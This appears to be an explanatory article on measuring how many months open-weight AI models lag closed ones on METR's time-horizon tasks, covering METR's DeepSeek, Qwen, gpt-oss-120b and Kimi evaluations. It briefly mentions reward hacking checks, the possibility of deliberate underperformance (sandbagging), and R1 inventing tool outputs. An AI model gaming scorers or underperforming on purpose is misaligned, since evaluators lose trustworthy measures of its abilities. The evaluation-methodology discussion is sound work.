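# How far open-weight AI models trail closed models on long agentic tasks

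## What it means to be months behind on task horizons

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen series, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, runs only on its developer's own service or on hosts the developer has licensed. The strongest closed models generally outperform the strongest open-weight ones, and people who follow the field often express the gap as the number of months open models are behind. That number helps estimate how long an ability stays inside one company's service, under that company's safeguards, before anyone with enough hardware can run a model that has it.

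To estimate how many months one model trails another, testers have to convert a difference in scores into a difference in dates, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that. The best-known score for long, multi-step tasks is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in March 2025.

### Agents and scaffolds

On its own, a language model only generates text. It becomes an agent when a tester runs it inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a command line, shows it the result of each action, manages its memory and keeps it working until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget. The score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. METR used one general-purpose scaffold of its own for most models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research group Epoch AI republishes METR's results.

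Elicitation means finding the scaffold, prompts and settings that bring out a model's best performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with a running list of measurements, describes its process. Staff try a new model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures that look spurious, then run the model on a larger, separate test set. For an open-weight model, METR also looks for an inference provider (a company whose servers run the model) that gives stable, correct output and promises to retain no data, since most of the test tasks are private. A fault at any of these steps can lower an open model's score even though its weights are unchanged.

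### How METR computes a time horizon

A task horizon describes a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks to measure this. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. One HCAST task, converting data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples, takes about 56 minutes. Seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer.

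To time the tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (Two successes at 30 and 120 minutes give a task length of 60 minutes, not the arithmetic mean of 75.) When it has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians, report in their re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that 29% of tasks in the current suite rely on such estimates. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. The human times are also noisy. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

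Next the agent attempts each task several times. The 2025 paper used eight runs per task, and METR's current page gives six. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious successes for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve of success probability against the logarithm of human time:

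p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are parameters fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight so that no family dominates the fit.

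Take an invented open-weight model called Elm, with six runs on each of five tasks. It succeeds five times on a 12-minute task, four times on a 30-minute task, three times on a one-hour task, twice on a two-hour task and once on a five-hour task. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 passes exactly through all five points (real data are never this neat), so Elm's 50% horizon is one hour. The length at which Elm should succeed 80% of the time comes from the same curve:

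80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Elm's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Among real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A lag can be measured at either level, and the results can differ. If an open model's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer than a closed model's does, the open model will look further behind at 80% than at 50%.

Estimates of h are imprecise. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for models near the top of the suite. Additional successes can also lower the estimate. When METR's March note replaced every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a record with no easy failures allows a steeper curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out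 that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the frontier moved during 2025, and argues that these are too few to support some conclusions, including comparisons of open and closed models. The larger suite reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. GPT-5's horizon in Time Horizon 1.1 is 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480.

### What the horizon does not measure

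A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person an hour. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the figure does not mean that an agent can run for an hour unattended. It also does not mean that a model completes half of everything that takes a person an hour. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon at the time, 2 hours and 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

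The time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs a model can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the human times are closer to those of a new hire or a contractor than to those of someone who knows the project. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Horizons also depend heavily on the field. The January note reports horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A model six months behind on METR's horizon is therefore six months behind on self-contained software, machine-learning and security tasks, and its lag on other work could be longer or shorter.

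### First crossing and trend conversion

Suppose three invented closed models came out before Elm.

| Model | Access | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | closed | day 0 | 40 minutes |
| Birch | closed | day 120 | 75 minutes |
| Cedar | closed | day 270 | 160 minutes |
| Elm | open-weight | day 300 | 60 minutes |

The first-crossing method finds the earliest date on which any closed model reached Elm's score of 60 minutes. Ash fell short and Birch passed it on day 120, so the lag is 300 − 120 = 180 days, or 5.9 months. The method doesn't require a theory of how fast AI improves, but it is coarse. Birch scored well above 60 minutes, so if closed developers had released a slightly better model every week, one of those models would have reached 60 minutes before day 120. Analysts can also use a fixed score instead of the open model's own. At 40 minutes, which Ash reached on day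 0, the lag is 300 days, provided that no open model reached it before Elm.

That proviso matters a lot in practice because nobody tests every model. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable systems, and it re-measured only 14 of its 33 earlier models for Time Horizon 1.1. The measured lag is too short if an untested closed model reached the score earlier, and too long if an untested open model did. The first model past a threshold is also disproportionately likely to have scored above its true ability by luck. When testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at a lucky early crossing.

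Trend conversion uses the ratio of two horizons and the speed of the frontier. Assume that the closed frontier's horizon doubles every D days and that some closed reference model sits on that trend. Going back D days from the reference's release halves the frontier's horizon, going back 2D days quarters it, and so on. The number of halvings needed to get down to the open model's horizon is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Add the time between the two releases and the result is the lag:

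lag = (open release date − reference release date) + D × log2(reference horizon / open horizon)

With Cedar as the reference, the ratio is 160/60 and its logarithm is 1.42. At D = 131 days, Elm's lag is 30 + 185 = 215 days, about 7.1 months. This method needs only one closed model and works even when no closed model scored close to the open one, but it relies on horizons growing exponentially at a steady rate. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in calculating horizons, so METR observed that steady growth and the calculation does not guarantee it.

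### Which doubling time

METR has published several values of the doubling time, D. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found 207 days. A year later, with Time Horizon 1.1, METR found 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, while the full series from 2019 still gave 196.5 days. Elm's lag depends on which value is used, and the size of the difference depends on the reference model.

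| Models in the fit | Doubling time (95% interval) | Published | Elm's lag, from Cedar | Elm's lag, from Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 2025 | 10.6 months | 8.1 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | January 2026 | 7.1 months | 7.3 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (none given) | January 2026 | 5.1 months | 6.9 months |

With Cedar, whose horizon is far above Elm's, the slowest trend gives twice the lag of the fastest. With Birch, the three answers lie within about five weeks of one another, because most of the lag is calendar time and D applies only to a small ratio between the horizons. A careful conversion therefore starts from the closed model whose horizon is nearest to the open one's. If the nearest horizon is still far away, the trend should be fitted to the years in which the frontier moved between the two horizons. For open models released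 in 2025, that favours a D of 131 or 89 days over 207, since the longest series goes back to GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds. The 89-day figure is the least reliable because it comes from the shortest period, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own fit from 2024 onward, which contained only seven frontier models.

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure, lowering recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. The correction changed the trend only slightly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party reference page, gives a corrected doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

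As the doubling time D shrinks, the same lag in months means a larger gap in task horizon. If D is 207 days, a model six months behind has a horizon a little over half as long as the frontier's. If D is 89 days, its horizon is about a quarter as long. Open models could therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in the length of task they can handle.

A subtler problem with the conversion is that equal ratios of human time can represent different increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-fitted METR's data with a flexible curve instead of a straight line relating difficulty to log time. They found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. An open model with a horizon between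 2 and 30 minutes may therefore be closer in ability to a 30-minute model than the ratio suggests, in which case a conversion at constant D would overstate its lag.

A factor-of-two error in one measured horizon changes the estimated lag by one doubling time, which is 131 days, or 4.3 months, at the post-2023 pace. Estimating the lag by first crossing is no more reliable. If Elm's true horizon were 120 minutes, the first closed model to match it would be Cedar and the lag would be one month. If it were 30 minutes, the first match would be Ash and the lag would be almost ten months. These extremes overstate the uncertainty, because an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction and part of the error cancels in a comparison. But METR says in its January note only that errors between models are "a bit smaller", so a difference of a month or two between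 two estimates of lag should not carry much weight.

This cancellation works only if both models were tested on the same tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR moved to the new suite. Comparing an open model's horizon on the old suite with GPT-5's on the new one would add 83 days to the open model's lag at a doubling time of D = 131 days, even though neither model changed.

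On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, which contains no task longer than 30 hours and few close to that length. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study of coding agents, follows METR's practice and excludes models above 16 hours from its trend fits. The newest closed models therefore can't serve as references when lag is estimated by trend conversion. First crossing still works if the open model's horizon is well under 16 hours, because the closed model that first matched it will be older and have a usable score.

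METR has since extended its tests. It published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that are much longer and more open-ended than those in the original suite. The doubling times of 207, 131 and 89 days all predate that change.

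### Which dates, and in which direction

Even with every horizon fixed, the lag in months depends on which dates are compared. METR plots each model at the date its developer first announced it, but some comparisons use the date of the test report. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and METR added its result on 6 March, so counting from the report adds a month and a half. If an analyst dates the open model by its report and the closed one by its release, the measured lag grows by that full delay.

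The lag also grows after an open model is released. Elm was 5.9 months behind on the day it came out. If no better open model has come out by day 420, the best open model then matches what closed models could do 300 days earlier, a lag of 9.9 months. The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open model comes out, and then it drops. Estimates made on release days measure the lag at its lowest points, so they make open models look closer than they are on an average day.

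The gap can be estimated backward or forward. A backward-looking estimate starts from an open model and finds how long ago closed models were at its level. A forward-looking estimate starts from a closed model and finds how long open models took to catch up. Once an open model has matched a closed one, both estimates give the same number of days for that pair and differ only in the date attached to it. If no open model has matched a closed model yet, only a minimum gap is known. On day 300, for example, Birch has been out for 180 days and Cedar for 30, and no open model has matched either, so their gaps are at least 180 and 30 days.

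If an analyst drops these unfinished gaps, a forward-looking series understates the lag for recent models. For closed models released three months ago, the only finished gaps are shorter than three months, so the lag seems to shrink toward the present even if it hasn't. An analyst can instead keep the unfinished gaps in the data as minimum values, as medical statisticians do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Another option is to look backward and attach each gap to the open model that closed it, which makes this year's figure comparable with last year's. This backward-looking figure measures how far behind today's open models are. It predicts when they will match today's closed models only if the lag holds steady.

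All of this treats the best closed model available to the public as the closed frontier, but developers have better ones in-house. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported on 5 November 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that the evidence included test scores for three internal models stronger than any the public has seen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed the training runs of its recent unreleased models between July and October, so the oldest of them had existed for at least three months when METR reported. Open models are further behind these internal models than any public comparison can show. How much further is hard to say, partly because the reported scores come from Anthropic's own composite index of benchmarks and not from time horizons, and partly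 because developers of open-weight models also finish training before they release, so counting unreleased models only on the closed side would overstate the lag.

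## METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, March and June 2025

METR published three reports on Chinese open-weight models in the first half of 2025. The first, on 12 February, covered DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. The second, on 5 March, covered DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had released on 20 January. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The third report, on 27 June, covered several DeepSeek and Qwen models.

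METR's *Evaluation reports* lists thirteen evaluations through November 2025. METR did ten of them in partnership with developers of closed models, and the three on DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement.

All three reports are now out of date, because DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, are much stronger than anything METR tested in these rounds. The 2025 reports are still useful because METR described its set-up in detail and, for V3 and R1, gave the lag in months, so readers can check the lag against the results behind it.

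### How METR ran DeepSeek-R1

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* reports a test of whether R1 went beyond existing models in dangerous abilities, namely carrying out cyberattacks, automating AI research, or copying itself and adapting without human help. METR used 76 tasks that take a skilled person between five minutes and eight hours. Seven came from RE-Bench and 69 from METR's own collection, most of it private. For 18 tasks, METR had no human completion time that it wanted to use, so it estimated one from a close reading of the task. The suite was older than the 170-task one that Kwa and colleagues described later that month, and it lacked the later suite's tasks that take only a few seconds.

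METR ran R1 on a third party's servers. For the RE-Bench part, METR says it used Fireworks to keep its tasks out of DeepSeek's training data. The provider's service was unstable, and METR threw out about 3% of runs because they timed out.

The scaffold was a version of Triframe, which METR had built to make a model consider several options before each action. One turn of the loop went like this:

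1. R1 wrote a plan for what to do next.
2. It wrote three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, so that a bad plan would not spoil every option.
3. It rated all six commands twice, on a scale from −2 to 2.
4. Triframe executed the command with the highest average rating, and the loop began again with the result.

For example, a command with ratings of 2 and 1 would rank above one with ratings of 2 and 0. R1 planned, acted and judged at every step, so it generated far more text per action than a model in a simpler loop would.

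R1 also lacked native function calling, a fixed format that many models learn for requesting tools, so METR told it to put each command in a fenced code block (text between two rows of backticks). If R1 wrote several blocks at once, the scaffold executed the first and discarded everything after it. METR also removed R1's earlier chains of thought from the history it saw at each step, because they were so long. These changes raised R1's score on the development tasks. METR ran R1 at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 1, although DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7, and found no statistically significant change at 0.6.

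Each run could use up to 8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and up to 10 hours. R1 often wasted tokens and time on rambling, second-guessing and repeated work, and it did not shorten its reasoning even when told that its budget was nearly gone. METR thought a higher cap might raise the score.

METR spent less than a week on elicitation, which it called "moderate". That work noticeably improved R1's results, which suggests that more would have improved them further. METR also did not check whether R1 was deliberately underperforming. The lag reported below therefore applies only to R1 as METR ran it in early 2025.

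### The horizon result

METR put R1's 50% horizon at slightly over 35 minutes and V3's at slightly under 33. R1 was slightly ahead of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. It was well behind the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (METR calls this version "New" and the June version "Old".) At an 80% success rate, the models ranked in the same order, and none had a horizon longer than 20 minutes.

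METR concluded that R1 performed roughly at the level of the frontier in September 2024 and found no significant evidence that it had autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models. However, METR estimated that R1 provided this level of performance 5 to 28 times more cheaply, depending on the inference provider.

The two-minute difference between R1 and V3 is too small to mean much. METR's February report, *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), put V3's horizon at about 30 minutes. By March, the figure for the same model was nearly 33 minutes, after METR had dropped some buggy or noisy tasks and replaced a general pass mark of 0.8 with a separate threshold for each task. Those revisions moved V3's horizon by about as much as the difference between V3 and R1. METR also ran R1 on slightly more tasks than the other models, and it found a smaller gap between the two DeepSeek models on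 a different set of tasks.

R1 probably also benefited from a larger token budget. V3's cap in the February report was 2 million tokens, a quarter of R1's. R1 needed more tokens for its reasoning, but the difference makes its small lead even less impressive.

### The AI research tasks

RE-Bench tasks are closer to research than the other tasks. Each starts with machine-learning code that works but could be much better, and the agent must run experiments to improve it. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means the agent matched a reference solution that an expert had worked on for much longer than eight hours. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts, who averaged 0.64.

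METR used six of the seven problems for this part of the evaluation. It left out the one on predicting how performance changes with scale, because models often did well on it by picking lucky numbers, and the test gave each model many chances to do so.

METR ran R1 for 30 minutes at a time and kept the best result within each time budget. A one-hour score was the better of two runs, a two-hour score the best of four, and a 16-hour score the best of 32. METR extended the human data in a similar way, using the better of two experts' eight-hour attempts to represent 16 hours of human work. METR used the AIDE scaffold here, which had done better than Triframe in early trials. R1 did the main work and V3 gave it feedback, because giving feedback was easy and R1 was slow.

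With 16 hours per problem, R1 performed like a human expert at the 28th percentile, a small improvement on V3, which had reached the 24th percentile with 8 hours. R1 needed 16 hours to do about as well as OpenAI's o1, the full successor to o1-preview, did in one hour.

METR's summary ranks R1 level with V3 and with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of May 2024, but its results section ranks R1 below both GPT-4o and Claude 3, an Anthropic model from March 2024. The second ranking may be left over from the V3 report, which has the same sentence with only the model's name changed. Either way, R1 was well behind o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) at open-ended machine-learning work.

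METR decided that R1's slowness did not explain why it trailed o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). R1's long chains of thought made it slow, and a slow model gets less done in the half-hour limit, but METR found that R1 split its time between thinking and executing commands in a similar way to the other models.

### Why reasoning added so little

R1 is V3 with further training to reason, so comparing the two should show what reasoning adds. METR called the result "striking" because reasoning training had improved OpenAI's models much more. In data METR published later, GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9 minutes and o1-preview had one of 22 minutes.

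DeepSeek's own results hint at the cause, because R1's reasoning helped more on programming contests than on fixing or editing existing code. METR notes that R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, which both use contest problems. Its lead was 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing bugs in real software projects, and 3 on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing. A contest problem states everything the solver needs to know and can be answered in one go, while work on an existing project requires a model to find out what is there, act on it, and notice when an action has gone wrong.

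The transcripts METR read fit this explanation. R1 was good at mathematics and programming and could sometimes write a correct medium-length program at the first attempt. Its failures came when it had to act in an environment. Sometimes it called a tool inside its chain of thought and then made up the output. METR asked for exactly one command at a time, and R1 occasionally gave none or several. It also kept trying and failing to debug broken code when METR thought it would have done better to start again.

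Failures like these matter more as tasks get longer, and R1 was bad at recovering from them. A model that makes an unrecoverable mistake on 2% of its steps would finish a 10-step task about 82% of the time, but a 100-step task only 13% of the time. Better reasoning can make each step more likely to be right, but if the model invents a tool's output and builds on it, every later step starts from false information.

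V3 had a similar problem. In February, METR had watched it repeat the same action many times, misread its scores because of arithmetic mistakes, and generally behave like a chatbot given control of a computer. METR suspected that both models struggled because DeepSeek had given them little or no training to work as agents. It speculated that basic training of that kind could significantly improve either one. Outsiders could have tried to close this part of the lag by training the models further.

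### Checking the seven months

In its summary of the R1 evaluation, METR put the best open-weight models level with the state of the art from 7 months earlier, but it did not show how it calculated that gap. The table below gives the results of the obvious calculations, using release dates from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's horizon data.

| Closed model | How R1 compared | Counted to | Lag |
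|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), 22 October 2024 | well below, on the horizon | R1's release | 3.0 months |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | slightly above, on the horizon | R1's release | 4.3 months |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | slightly above, on the horizon | METR's report | 5.7 months |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | level, on RE-Bench | R1's release | 8.3 months |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | level, on RE-Bench | METR's report | 9.7 months |

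All five figures come from one evaluation of one model, and none of them is 7. The longest is more than three times the shortest.

The choice of end date accounts for 1.4 months of the spread, which is the time METR took to test R1 and publish the result. Counting from one model's release to the other's is fairer because it excludes that delay.

Choosing between o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) is harder because R1 falls between them. The anonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes this as a general problem with measuring the gap. Matching a model to the next closed model above it underestimates the lag, and matching it to the next one below overestimates it. (First crossing, strictly applied, always uses the one above.) scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trends fitted to both groups, but acknowledges that this hides any sudden break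 in either trend. For R1, the models above and below give lags of 3.0 and 4.3 months, so the choice makes little difference.

The lag depends most on the type of task. At release, R1 trailed closed models by three to four months on METR's mixed suite and by more than eight months on RE-Bench, which tests AI research. The RE-Bench lag rises to 10.6 months if the right match is Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March 2024. METR found V3 on a par with Claude 3 Opus in February 2025, and R1 was only marginally better than V3.

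V3 shows the same effect over a wider range of tests, because METR also gave it GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions that involve no agentic work. To check whether DeepSeek's published score came from training on the questions, METR tested V3 on the original set, a version that o1 had paraphrased, and 18 unpublished GPQA questions. V3 did about as well on the paraphrased questions and around 10% better on the unpublished ones, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the score. On all three sets it performed like Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which came out 2.1 months before it. On the autonomy tasks V3 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old), released 6.2 months before it, and on RE-Bench it matched Claude 3 Opus, released 9.8 months before it. METR compared V3 with only two closed models on GPQA, and an earlier one may have reached the same score, so the 2.1 months could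 be too short. Still, V3 looks further behind the more a test depends on sustained, independent work.

The 7-month figure may come from a comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old), released on 20 June 2024. In its February report, METR had put open models level with the state of the art of 6 months earlier, and V3 came out 6.2 months after that Claude model. R1 came out exactly 7 months after it. If METR kept the same reference and added the time between the two DeepSeek releases, it would get both the 6-month and 7-month figures. METR may instead have chosen a figure between the horizon result and the much worse RE-Bench result. Both explanations are guesses. Either way, 7 months overstates R1's lag on time horizon, which METR itself matched to September 2024, and understates its lag on AI research tasks.

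### The June 2025 results

METR's second round of tests, on 27 June, was the first to include Qwen models. On the same day, METR added V3 and the Qwen models to its running list of time horizons, which had included R1 since 6 March and by then used the 170-task suite. The table gives the horizons as *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces them. It also gives each model's lag at release behind the first closed model that scored higher and behind the best closed model that scored lower. V3-0324 and R1-0528 are updates that DeepSeek released in March and May 2025.

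| Open-weight model | Release | 50% horizon | Lag to the closed model above | Lag to the closed model below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 2.2 minutes | 14.8 months (GPT-4) | 26.8 months (GPT-3.5) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 5.2 minutes | 18.2 months (GPT-4) | 30.2 months (GPT-3.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 18.5 minutes | 6.2 months (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Old) | 7.5 months (GPT-4o) |
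| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 26.9 minutes | 3.0 months (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, New) | 4.3 months (o1-preview) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 23.3 minutes | 5.0 months (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, New) | 6.3 months (o1-preview) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 32.2 minutes | 5.7 months (o1) | 7.2 months (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, New) |

DeepSeek's best model of mid-2025, R1-0528, was at the level of the best closed models of late 2024. It scored a little above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), released in October, and below o1, released in December.

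The older models' horizons were all shorter than in the March report. R1's fell from 35 minutes to 27, and V3's from almost 33 to 18.5. The horizon of o1-preview, a closed model that had been just behind R1, fell to 22 minutes. Because the new suite lowered the horizons of open and closed models alike, R1 still ranked between o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and its lag was still 3.0 to 4.3 months.

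V3's horizon fell more than R1's, so the gain from reasoning now looks larger than it first did. In March R1's horizon was about 6% longer than V3's, and in the later data it is 45% longer. That is still much less than OpenAI's gain between GPT-4o and o1-preview, where the horizon more than doubled. Part of the change might come from the scaffold. Epoch AI lists the modular scaffold for most of these models, but METR had found in February that it was too simple for V3, although it worked well for most frontier models. METR added R1 and V3 to the list almost four months apart, so it may have run them differently.

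The two Qwen models were much further behind than any DeepSeek model. Qwen2.5-72B had a horizon of 5.2 minutes, slightly shorter than the 5.4 minutes of GPT-4, which was 18 months older. Qwen2-72B came out 15 months after GPT-4 but scored less than half as high, so 15 months probably understates its lag. Comparing the Qwen models with closed models that scored below them gives even longer lags, but mostly because no frontier model came out in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so 18 months is clearly the better figure for Qwen2.5-72B.

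Both Qwen models came out in 2024, so their results reflect the open models of that year and can't show how Alibaba compared with closed developers in June 2025. The results are consistent with METR's remark in the V3 report that open models had previously lagged much further behind. METR's example was DeepSeek-V2, a May 2024 model that did worse than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. However, the horizon data include none of Meta's Llama models, so the best open model of 2024 may have been closer to the frontier than Qwen was.

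By these figures, the lag fell from 18 months in September 2024 to 3 months in January 2025, then grew again. It had reached 7.1 months by 28 May, when DeepSeek released R1-0528, its first model with a longer horizon than R1's. That release reduced the lag to 5.7 months.

Converting time horizons to months of lag using the trend's doubling time gives similar results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) as the reference and a doubling time of 131 days, R1 was 3.6 months behind at release and R1-0528 was 6.6 months behind. With a doubling time of 207 days, the lags are 3.9 and 6.3 months.

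DeepSeek's gap to the best closed model grew faster in horizon than in time. When R1 came out, the best closed model was OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 41 minutes, about one and a half times R1's. When R1-0528 came out, the best was OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 1.6 hours, about three times R1-0528's. In the four months between the two DeepSeek releases, DeepSeek lengthened its best horizon by 20%, while the closed developers more than doubled theirs.

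R1's 3.0-month lag is sensitive to small measurement errors. If METR had measured R1's horizon as three minutes longer, R1 would have passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the next closed model up would have been o1, and the lag would have been 1.5 months. If the horizon had been five minutes shorter, the lag would have been 4.3 months. *AI Doubling Rate* gives only point estimates, but METR's usual factor-of-two error is far more than three or five minutes. For R1-0528, an error of that size would put the lag anywhere between 1.4 and 11.2 months. Even if part of the error cancels between models, the increase from 3.0 to 5.7 months could be partly or wholly noise.

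*how far behind are open models*, which pools many public and private benchmarks, gives some outside support for the increase. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The horizon ratio rose from one and a half to three, which is more than an error of a few minutes could produce. The best reading of METR's two rounds is that DeepSeek came within about three to four months of the closed frontier in January 2025, on tasks of about half an hour, and was probably some six months behind by the end of May.

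METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation reports up to September 2026, and every entry after the June report concerns a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR continued to add open models to its time horizons, though, including gpt-oss-120b on 6 August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking on 19 November.

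## METR's tests of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, August and November 2025

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 45 minutes for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. It estimated 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released on 6 November. That was the longest horizon METR had measured for an open-weight model.

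METR published far less about these tests than about its tests of DeepSeek's models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says it evaluated both models and refers readers to its online dashboard for the data. METR ran Kimi on the servers of Novita AI, an inference provider. Its tracker doesn't list the scaffold used for either model, and METR picks from several, including Triframe, a simpler loop called ReAct, and the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Readers therefore can't judge how well METR elicited these two models' abilities, though they can for DeepSeek-R1.

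The table sets METR's figures beside those of the closed models that matter for the comparison. They all come from the original 170-task suite.

| Model | Access | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | closed | 5 December 2024 | 41 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 24 February 2025 | 56 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o4-mini | closed | 16 April 2025 | 79 minutes | 16 minutes |
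| o3 | closed | 16 April 2025 | 94 minutes | 21 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 5 August 2025 | 45 minutes | 7 minutes |
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 138 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open-weight | 6 November 2025 | 58 minutes | 12 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | closed | 19 November 2025 | 173 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 24 November 2025 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes |

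### The lag of gpt-oss-120b

The first closed model to pass 45 minutes was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so gpt-oss-120b was 5.3 months behind at release. Measured from o1, the closed model just below that mark, the lag is 8.0 months. If gpt-oss-120b's horizon is off by a factor of two, the lag could be anywhere from about four to ten months, so this result is compatible with the 5.7-month lag for DeepSeek's R1-0528 in May.

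OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 in the same week, but GPT-5's time horizon was three times as long. Part of the gap between open and closed models in August 2025 therefore came from OpenAI's choice of which model to release with open weights, not from a lack of skill or computing power.

### Kimi K2 Thinking's lag

The first closed models to reach Kimi's time horizon were o3 and o4-mini, which came out on 16 April, 204 days (6.7 months) before Kimi. Kimi is often matched instead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives a lag of 255 days (8.4 months), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon in the table is 56 minutes, two minutes shorter than Kimi's.

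Kimi's two-minute lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is trivial in a measurement this noisy. METR's first estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in March 2025, was 59 minutes, which would have put it ahead of Kimi. METR also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks with its old and new testing software and got 56 and 59 minutes. Rerunning one closed model can therefore change Kimi's lag from 6.7 months to 8.4. Measuring the lag at a fixed score avoids this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first closed model to reach 56 minutes, and Kimi was the first open model that METR found above that score, so the gap at 56 minutes lasted 8.4 months.

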